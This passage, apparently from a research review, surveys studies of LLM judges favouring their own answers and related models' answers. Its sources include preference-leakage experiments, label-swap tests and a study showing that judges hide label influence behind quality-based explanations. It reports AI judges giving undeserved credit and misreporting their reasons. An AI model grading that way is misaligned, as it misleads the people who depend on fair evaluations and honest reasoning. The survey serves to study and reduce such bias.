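To check this, the researchers repeated the test with only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, MMLU and code, the difference was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B, with standard errors of about 2.5. It was at or below zero for the other eight judges. The three judges with positive differences must therefore have been responding to something besides the final answer, such as the reasoning or the style.

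The test also changes what earlier results imply about letting judges reason before they decide. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning sharply reduced the undeserved rate on mathematics, for example from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But this could happen just because reasoning helps a judge spot mistakes in anyone's answer. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' votes for their own answers with their votes for substitutes, and found that reasoning had an inconsistent effect on the difference. It fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen 2.5 14B on mathematics.

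### When the substitute is a sibling

The substitutes in the main test included models from the judge's own family. If a judge favours its whole family, those siblings also get extra votes, and the test subtracts part of the preference it is trying to measure:

measured difference = *s* − *w* × *f*

Here *s* is the judge's extra support for its own wrong answers, *f* is its extra support for siblings' wrong answers, and *w* is the share of substitutes that come from siblings. If *s* is 10 points, *f* is 8 points and half the substitutes come from siblings, the test gives 10 − 4 = 6 points. If all of them came from siblings, it would give 2. A small remainder for self-preference therefore does not rule out same-family preference, and a strong same-family preference could be why the remainder is small.

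Roytburg and colleagues reran the analysis without siblings, and the results barely changed. A strong family-wide preference is therefore unlikely to have hidden much self-preference in their data overall. Some judges could still have such a family-wide preference, because the rerun compares averages and families differ in how many siblings they supplied. A direct test would compare a judge's votes for a sibling's wrong answer with its votes for an unrelated model's wrong answer to the same question.

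### Answers of equal quality

Most open-ended requests have no correct answer to check against, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, such as accuracy and depth. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

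Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers by the others, seeing every pair in both orders. The measure of bias was

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline is how often the judge picks a designated answer both times when comparing two equally good answers by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, made by the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

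Subtracting the baseline corrects for position bias, but it can't remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline counts each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one. Whenever the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two counts is a success, so the baseline is half the judge's share of stable verdicts, whatever its preferences. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, and always writes the longer one, would have a bias of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 even if it treated every other long answer the same way.

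Shared taste could explain much of the spread in bias between models. If most judges like the way LongCat writes, LongCat will seem to favour itself, and a model with a less popular style will seem biased against itself. These effects should roughly cancel out across the 20 models, and the average bias is only +0.017. The study is therefore weak evidence that models in general favour themselves, although some may.

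The matching was also rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts sorted cases chosen to be difficult into groups of equal quality, and agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs. Gemini, which did half the scoring, is made by Google, as are the two Gemma 3 models under test.

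Seven of the 20 judges also picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the quality gap was large, so their measured biases are not very informative. DeepSeek-R1 was right only 55% of the time, close to guessing.

The study does not measure same-family preference. A judge's rivals included other models from its own family, and if it favoured them too, its self-preference would look smaller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two preferences.

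### Rubrics and same-family preference

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) did separate them in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models, most released in 2025, graded their own and one another's answers against rubrics. The judging model saw one answer and one requirement at a time and decided whether the answer met it.

Programs could check the requirements in two of the three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. The researchers also used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to predict whether the code would pass each test.

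A false pass occurs when the judge accepts an answer that fails the requirement. The researchers compared the rates of false passes:

own ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers / rate on unrelated models' answers

family ratio = false-pass rate on siblings' answers / rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The family ratio leaves out the judge's own answers, so self-preference cannot inflate it. The third benchmark in the table, HealthBench, consists of medical conversations.

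| Judge | Own ratio, LiveCodeBench | Family ratio, LiveCodeBench | Family ratio, IFEval | Family ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
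| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |

On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 12 judges had a family ratio clearly above 1. On IFEval, all 12 ratios were above 1, but most were too uncertain to rule out chance. Judges can therefore favour models from their own family even when a task has a clear right answer.

The largest ratios overstate the contrast between judges, because a ratio grows quickly when a judge makes few mistakes about unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed 1.9% of unrelated models' failed tests, about 22% of those from its sibling GPT-oss, and 38.0% of its own (128 of 337). Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 58% of unrelated models' failed tests and about 69% of its sibling's. The gap between siblings and unrelated models is about 21 points for GPT-5 and 12 for Maverick, so the two judges differ much less by this measure than by their ratios of 11.91 and 1.20.

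Models that program well also make mistakes that are harder to spot, which can raise both ratios without favouritism. This may be why GPT-oss wrongly passed GPT-5's code more often than its own. Pombal and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's own ratio using only tests that both GPT-5 and a rival had failed, and it was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Test difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the ratio, but two programs can fail the same test because of different mistakes, one easier to spot than the other. These checks also covered only GPT-5's verdicts on its own code, so they don't show how much of the family ratio comes from mistakes that are hard to spot.

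The confidence intervals for these ratios are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated a judge's verdicts on tests of the same problem as independent. LiveCodeBench has about 32 tests per problem, and a judge that misunderstands one problem can wrongly pass many of its tests at once.

HealthBench has 48,562 requirements, many of them matters of opinion, so the researchers used a majority vote of five of the judges as the reference. This probably hides some favouritism, because the voters came from all five families, including that of the judge being tested. When the researchers removed that family from the vote, GPT-oss's own ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

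The paper also reports how far each judge's HealthBench scores were from the reference, after subtracting the judge's leniency. Excluding judges' scores for their own answers, the same-family lift in these figures averages about 0.9 points out of 100 across the 12 candidates, from −2.1 for Llama 4 Scout to +4.8 for Gemma 3 12B. The +4.8 comes almost entirely from the scores given by Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate judge.

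GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high by this measure, but GPT-oss, also an OpenAI model, scored it 2.0 points too low. The two Claude judges scored GPT-5 too high by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

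## Experiments on shared training and similar errors

Most developers do not disclose their training data, so Li and colleagues trained their own "student" models on text from a known generator, then had judges related to that generator grade the students. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, calls the extra credit these judges gave the students "preference leakage", because the judge's preferences leak into the student through its training data.

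### Students trained on a judge's answers

The researchers used three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, both to generate training data and to judge the models trained on it. Each of the three answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each generator's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, since that training might have included other models' output. The six fine-tuned models, or students, then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the judges compared their answers in pairs.

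Suppose student A learned from judge A and student B from judge B. The preference leakage score is

score = ½ × [(*w*(A) − *m*(A)) / *m*(A) + (*w*(B) − *m*(B)) / *m*(B)]

Here *w*(A) is student A's win rate under its own judge, and *m*(A) is the average of its win rates under the two judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points above the average of 45.95%, or 19.9% higher. Gemini's student won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% higher than the average for that student. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

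When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points, which is 18.3 here. Both judges contribute to that gap, so if they were equally biased, each would add about 9 points for its own student.

The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks for each pair of judges, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later.

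| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A score near zero means the two judges agreed about the students, which can happen even if one of them is biased. If GPT-4o favours its own student and Llama happens to rate the same style highly, the score for that pair will be close to zero. The researchers also had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against these human verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

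### Results by degree of relation

For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the generator. All the student models in this comparison were Mistral 7B.

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator learned from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
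| Generator learned from the judge, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training answers for a new Mistral model. The new student never saw the judge's text, yet the judge favoured it almost as much as a student that had learned from the judge directly. Leakage can therefore pass through an intermediate model, even when the prompts change. The researchers did not test the opposite case, in which the judge is a descendant of the generator.

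For the "same series" row, GPT-4 Turbo judged students of GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the last row, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker models. Two judges that guessed would score about zero no matter how closely they were related to the generators, so some of the drop to 2.8% may come from poor judging.

### What creating the relationship makes possible

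Released models from one family usually share an architecture, pretraining text and later training data, so observing them cannot show which of these causes a judge's preference. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the paired students had the same starting model, prompts and training method, and differed only in the source of the answers they learned from. The disagreement between the judges must therefore come from something in those answers.

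The experiment can't show that the extra credit is undeserved, since a student may have learned from its judge a sensible idea of what makes a good answer. The human check is the only outside measure of quality, and it covers just 100 questions.

The students also learned from a single model, whereas a developer would normally mix several sources. When the researchers replaced part of the training data with answers written by humans or other models, the score fell along with the share of data from the original model. They found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

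### What the students inherited

The students picked up recognisable habits. A small text classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases, compared with about 33% for guessing. The judges did little better than chance when asked to identify their own students' work, so they probably were not favouring students they recognised.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

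| Judges | Original answers | Style removed | Format removed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair by almost half. But changing only the wording cut it by about a third, so much of the drop may come from having another model rewrite the text. The results for the Llama and Gemini pair are easier to interpret, because changing the wording made almost no difference, while removing style or format cut the score by over a fifth. Most of this pair's leakage remained, and it may depend on content or on stylistic habits that Qwen failed to remove.

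Leakage was also lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming, which fits a preference for style. Smaller students tended to show more leakage. Among Qwen3 students, for example, the score fell from 31.8% for the 0.6B model to 25.6% for the 14B. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn recurring features, such as format.

The way a student learns matters even more. In one test, students trained first on human-written answers and then, through direct preference optimisation, on the generators' verdicts about pairs of answers. They scored 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that copied the generators' answers. The low score is surprising if leakage comes from a shared idea of quality, because training on verdicts teaches that idea directly. However, the two methods may differ in how much they change a model. Putting four of a generator's answers in the prompt,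 without any training, gave a score of −2.7%.

Students can inherit their teacher's values as well as its way of writing. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested students trained on ordinary tasks that teachers with different value preferences had labelled. The training data contained no questions about opinions, but the students moved towards their own teacher's values for every teacher, task and student model in the experiment, by varying amounts. The experiment did not use the students as judges, but a judge that had acquired its teacher's values in this way might reward answers that express them.

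Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a model from their own family. Some of the change in scores could come from differences in leniency, since a harsh character would mark every story down. The small in-group effect suggests that a shared character alone does not produce favouritism as large as Li and colleagues found for student models that had copied a judge's writing.

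### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also be similar even if neither learned from the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity by how much more often models agree on multiple-choice questions than their accuracy predicts.

The adjustment is necessary because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, handles this in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

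CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, it is the sum over the options of *p*₁ × *p*₂, and the researchers average this over all questions. Expected agreement is the figure for two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

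expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give the correct option, and *k* is the number of options. If both averages are 0.6 and there are five options, expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/4 = 0.40. If the models actually agree 55% of the time, CAPA is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, whereas CAPA counts them only if they are the same.

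The researchers compared 9 judges with 39 candidates on 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Every candidate answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each candidate's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

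As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen 2.5 7B had got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B had got 51%. The judge therefore overrated both models, but it overrated the weaker one by more (30 percentage points, compared with 16).

Across all the candidates, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the candidate averaged 0.84. Much of this could come from accuracy, because weak candidates resemble a strong judge less and also deserve lower scores. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which relate the parts of score and similarity that accuracy does not predict. These ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and from 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. All nine were statistically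 significant, and squaring them shows that similarity accounted for between 12% and 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy did not explain.

A judge with no preference for any candidate can still produce this pattern if it compares each answer with the one it would give. Suppose a judge would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. Candidates A and B each get 60 right, including 50 of the 70 that the judge gets right. On the 30 questions that the judge gets wrong, A gives the same wrong answer as the judge 15 times and B does so 5 times. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, A scores 65 and B scores 55, although they are equally accurate.

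The association is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment in which researchers train the student models themselves. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of the accuracy of written answers, so controlling for it does not fully remove differences in quality. The candidates also included models from the judges' own families, so same-family preference contributes to the correlations.

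### Similarity across family lines

Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid self-preference. Goel and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the judge can still favour other models that resemble it. Removing the judge's whole family would not solve the problem if an unrelated company's model made similar mistakes. Companies train on much of the same public text, and many also use answers written by another company's model. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on another model's output keep detectable traces of it, and warns that agreement between models may therefore be inherited.

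Vicuna is an open-weight line of chatbots trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Because it is not an OpenAI model, a rule against judging one's own family would still let GPT-4 grade it. Li and colleagues compared the rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 judge, with those from human votes on LMArena. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and the judge itself ranked 1 place higher. With so few models, other differences between the leaderboards could easily cause gaps this small.

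A model's name is therefore a poor substitute for measuring similarity, and CAPA can be calculated from the models' answers alone, without their weights or training history. But Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so dissimilar judges may become harder to find.

### Judges and familiar text

A third explanation is that judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity:

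perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Awuni and colleagues recorded log-probabilities in their crossed panel that correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and 4 for the rest. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. A model's own text is usually the easiest for it to predict, and text from a related model or a student model should also be fairly easy, so a preference for familiar text would look like favouritism.

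Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. They first measured self-preference in eight models from 2023 as

bias = share of voters' choices of its own answer that the judge repeats − share of voters' choices of the other answer that the judge repeats

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them, which gives a bias score of 0.52. Noise in the votes could produce that score even if GPT-4 were unbiased. Voters chose GPT-4's answer 1,960 times and its rival's 278 times. If 7% of the votes went to the answer that most people would like less, about 147 of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would then also score about 0.52.

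The researchers next grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often judges and voters chose answer A in each group. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which left six open models. Four of these favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than voters did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later.

They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. A judge that favours itself for some reason besides familiarity should choose its own answer more often than an equally predictable answer by another model. Four of the six judges showed little difference. The exceptions were two weak models, Dolly v2 and StableLM.

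Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text, but they only observed existing answers, so answer quality could explain both the low perplexity and the high scores. Noisy votes could also exaggerate the difference between judges and voters.

Awuni and colleagues found that their same-family effect fell by 61% once they accounted for predictability. They wrote in September 2026 that a direct test would have to vary predictability while holding quality fixed.

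*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) comes closer, because it used pairs of answers in which one was known to be correct and the other wrong. The answers were in different languages, and the judge was M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for grading. The difference in perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge chose an English answer more often if the other answer was in Chinese than if it was also in English. Its verdicts therefore depended on more than familiarity, at least as perplexity measures it.

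### Telling the explanations apart

Inherited style, shared errors and familiar text often occur together. A student that copies a judge's answers will pick up its style, repeat some of its mistakes and write text that the judge can easily predict. But these three explanations for favouritism differ on when it should be strongest and what should reduce it.

| Explanation | Favouritism should be strongest | It should shrink if researchers |
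|---|---|---|
| Inherited style | On open-ended requests, where style counts for most | Rewrite all the answers in one neutral style |
| Shared errors | On questions the judge would answer wrongly itself | Give the judge a correct solution |
| Familiar text | For the most predictable answers, whoever wrote them | Make the answers equally predictable without changing their quality |

Inherited style fits the results of Li and colleagues best, because leakage was lowest on mathematics and fell when Qwen removed style or format. If shared errors were the cause, the effect would be strong on difficult mathematics problems, where a student could repeat its teacher's mistakes. Shared errors better explain the results of Goel and colleagues, whose judges had to decide whether factual answers were correct.

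Roytburg and colleagues ran a substitution test that compared a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a substitute containing the same mistake. Eight of eleven judges did not favour their own answer, which is consistent with shared errors as the explanation. Style or familiarity could explain the results for the other three.

Style and familiarity are the hardest to separate, since a familiar style is easier to predict. An experiment could use two versions of an answer that human raters consider equally good, one easier for judge A to predict and the other easier for judge B. If familiarity drives the scores, each judge should prefer the version it can predict more easily. If the judges instead reward particular features of style, such as headings or a formal tone, they should prefer versions with those features even when both versions are equally predictable.

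## Experiments that change or hide the author's name

A judge may also favour an answer because of its stated author. Researchers can test this by changing the stated author while keeping the text fixed. Any consistent change in score then comes from the label. The reverse experiment keeps the author the same and disguises the writing. If the judge then favours its own answers less, its preference depended partly on traits that the disguise removed.

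### Labelling work as the judge's own

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, published in August 2026, used a task that required no writing, so the candidates' writing style could not affect the scores. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

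Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The advantage fell to 0.003 points when the researchers controlled for leniency and for the quality of each model's selections, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They also found no significant self-preference when they included all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. The selections did differ by author, since a simple classifier traced half of them to the right model, compared with 10% by chance.

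The researchers next paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when it saw no labels. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge scored both under a true label and a false one, with these average results:

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
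| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Judges scored work about 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, and the real author made no detectable difference. Compared with the unlabelled scores, the "own" label added an average of 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but by less under the "own" label.

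A second test used research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a common style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so its effect depended on the criterion.

Neither test shows how judges treat their relatives. "Another language model" could mean a sibling or a stranger, and the labels named no family.

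### Telling a judge which model it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed the identity of the judging model. They showed it a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o answered in its own favour for 98% of the words when the other name was Gemini. Through the developer interface, it did so for 53%, no better than chance.

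The researchers suspected that the website's hidden instructions told the model that it was ChatGPT. When they added one line saying so to the developer version, the figure rose to 94%. When the line said that the model was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%. GPT-4o also favoured OpenAI over Google for 98% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and for 10% when told it was Gemini.

The company results suggest that a model's preference for its own name can extend to names connected with it. But word association differs from grading because the model has no answer to evaluate, so the name alone can determine its response.

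A later experiment came closer to grading, with ratings of job candidates and software on a 7-point scale. GPT-4o rated a security product 5.74 when it ran on GPT and 5.62 when it ran on Gemini. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. The assigned identity still changed the ratings, but only by tenths of a point. Instructions to be neutral made little difference. These ratings were of products that used a model, so they don't show how GPT-4o would grade answers written by a model.

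### Labels that name a family

The reputation attached to a real model name can affect scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores regardless of who wrote the text, while "Gemini" lowered them with every judge. Claude will therefore seem to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, even if both only share the other judges' opinion of the two names. To account for this, researchers need to compare a judge's response to its own family's name with unrelated judges' responses to the same name.

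In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested the effect of model family names on newer models by changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude". Three judges scored writing quality from 0 to 10. They first graded four texts that Popov had written without AI, 152 times under each filename, and then 90 texts by models from the judges' three families.

| Judge | Own family's name instead of a rival's, on human texts | Own family's name instead of a rival's, on its own family's texts | Extra credit for its own family's texts under a neutral filename |
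|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.55 |

The last column removes the effects of the judge's leniency and the general quality of each family's writing. Averaging each of the first two columns over the three judges cancels out the effects of the names' reputations. The remaining effect is −0.03 points on human texts and +0.06 on the family's own texts. For every judge, the text mattered more than the name. These results are direct evidence about families, although the last column includes self-preference if the same models wrote and judged the texts.

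The average effects are small, but the effects on particular texts were sometimes large. Compared with a rival's name, Sonnet's own family name lowered a book extract's score by 0.56 points and raised an exam answer's by 0.75. The way the judge received the text also mattered. Compared with a neutral filename, "Claude" raised the exam answer's score by 0.69 points when Popov sent the text through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. In a smaller test inside Anthropic's own software, the name made almost no difference to the score of pasted text and lowered the score of an uploaded file by 0.28. The results of a label test in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to results in another.

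*The Quiet Bundling*, a post on the Free Systems newsletter, reports a similar test on code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex graded 25 programs that the researchers had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex or a human, or left unattributed. Neither judge meaningfully favoured code with its own company's label.

The same two models did favour their own companies when asked to design a grading system, nearly always choosing their own model as the judge. Claude did this 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor, but 7% of the time without the built-in instructions of Anthropic's coding tool. A developer who lets a coding agent choose the judge may therefore get one from the agent's own company without noticing.

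### Recognising one's own writing

A judge could still recognise its own writing when an answer has no label. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were over 90% accurate. The models that recognised their own text best also preferred it most.

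The researchers saw this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference. They also swapped the author names on the summaries. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or when Llama 2 was the judge.

Recognition and preference can also go together because models claim good writing as their own. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two texts they had written and, separately, which was better. How often models preferred their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognised it, depending on the type of text. When the other text came from a stronger model, models were often worse than chance at recognising their own, as one would expect if they were claiming the better text.

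Some real recognition probably remains. The researchers estimated that 21 of 23 judge set-ups would do better than chance at recognising their own text in pairs when the rival was about equally strong. They also trained three models to recognise their own text, and the rate at which these models preferred it in pairs rose by a median of 25 percentage points. This supports a causal link between recognition and preference, but the training may also have taught the models to pick their own text whatever the question.

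Recognition is a weaker explanation for same-family preference. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models to identify the author of a text from a list of all ten. According to St. Amand and colleagues, the models tended to name well-known families regardless of who had written the text. The judges in the preference leakage experiments also favoured their students, even though they could identify them little better than chance.

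### Disguising the writing

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each judge then compared its own answer with a rival's. The researchers were most interested in cases where only the rival was right.

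They had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges in the main experiment then chose their own wrong answers less often. So did four others:

| Judge | Chose the correct rival: before, after (%) | Identified its own answer: before, after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8, 33.5 | 8.3, 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8, 32.2 | 67.0, 65.9 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 28.3, 31.4 | 76.2, 72.9 |
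| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6, 63.9 | 46.2, 42.8 |

Thirty people made 2,500 comparisons between the original answers and the versions with synonyms, and found no difference in quality. The synonyms had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer.

The benefit was modest, though, and three of the four judges in the table still chose their own wrong answers about two thirds of the time. Mistral Small did so even though it almost never identified its own writing, so self-preference does not seem to require recognition, at least not recognition the model can report. The synonyms also made some judges choose their own correct answers less often. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

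Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but it rose, as did the judge's ability to identify its own answer. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles matched. The human check covered only the synonyms, so the paraphrases may also have made the rivals' answers worse.

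The researchers swapped the explanations to test whether writing style or agreement had more influence on the judge. They paired the rival's correct choice with an explanation the judge had written, and the judge's own wrong choice with the rival's explanation. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct choice, which suggests that familiar writing can outweigh agreement. The two weaker judges moved towards their own wrong choice.

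These experiments measured only how judges treated their own answers. Both explanations could also apply to related models, which may share the judge's style and mistaken beliefs. The earlier experiment in which Qwen rewrote students' answers is better evidence about related models, and the favouritism in that experiment shrank but did not disappear.

### What blind grading can hide

Reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to check whether a label affected its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare pairs of stories, one labelled as written by a human and the other by a language model. Swapping the labels changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first story by 16 percentage points, and the rate for Gemma 3 27B by 45. The judges mentioned the labels in at most 1.5% of their explanations, and usually in none, citing the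 quality of the writing instead.

It is safer to remove model names before grading, including from filenames and from any place where an answer mentions the model that wrote it. Telling the judge which model it is can give a name in the text more influence. Asking a model to grade its earlier reply in the same conversation also reveals the author, even with no name attached.

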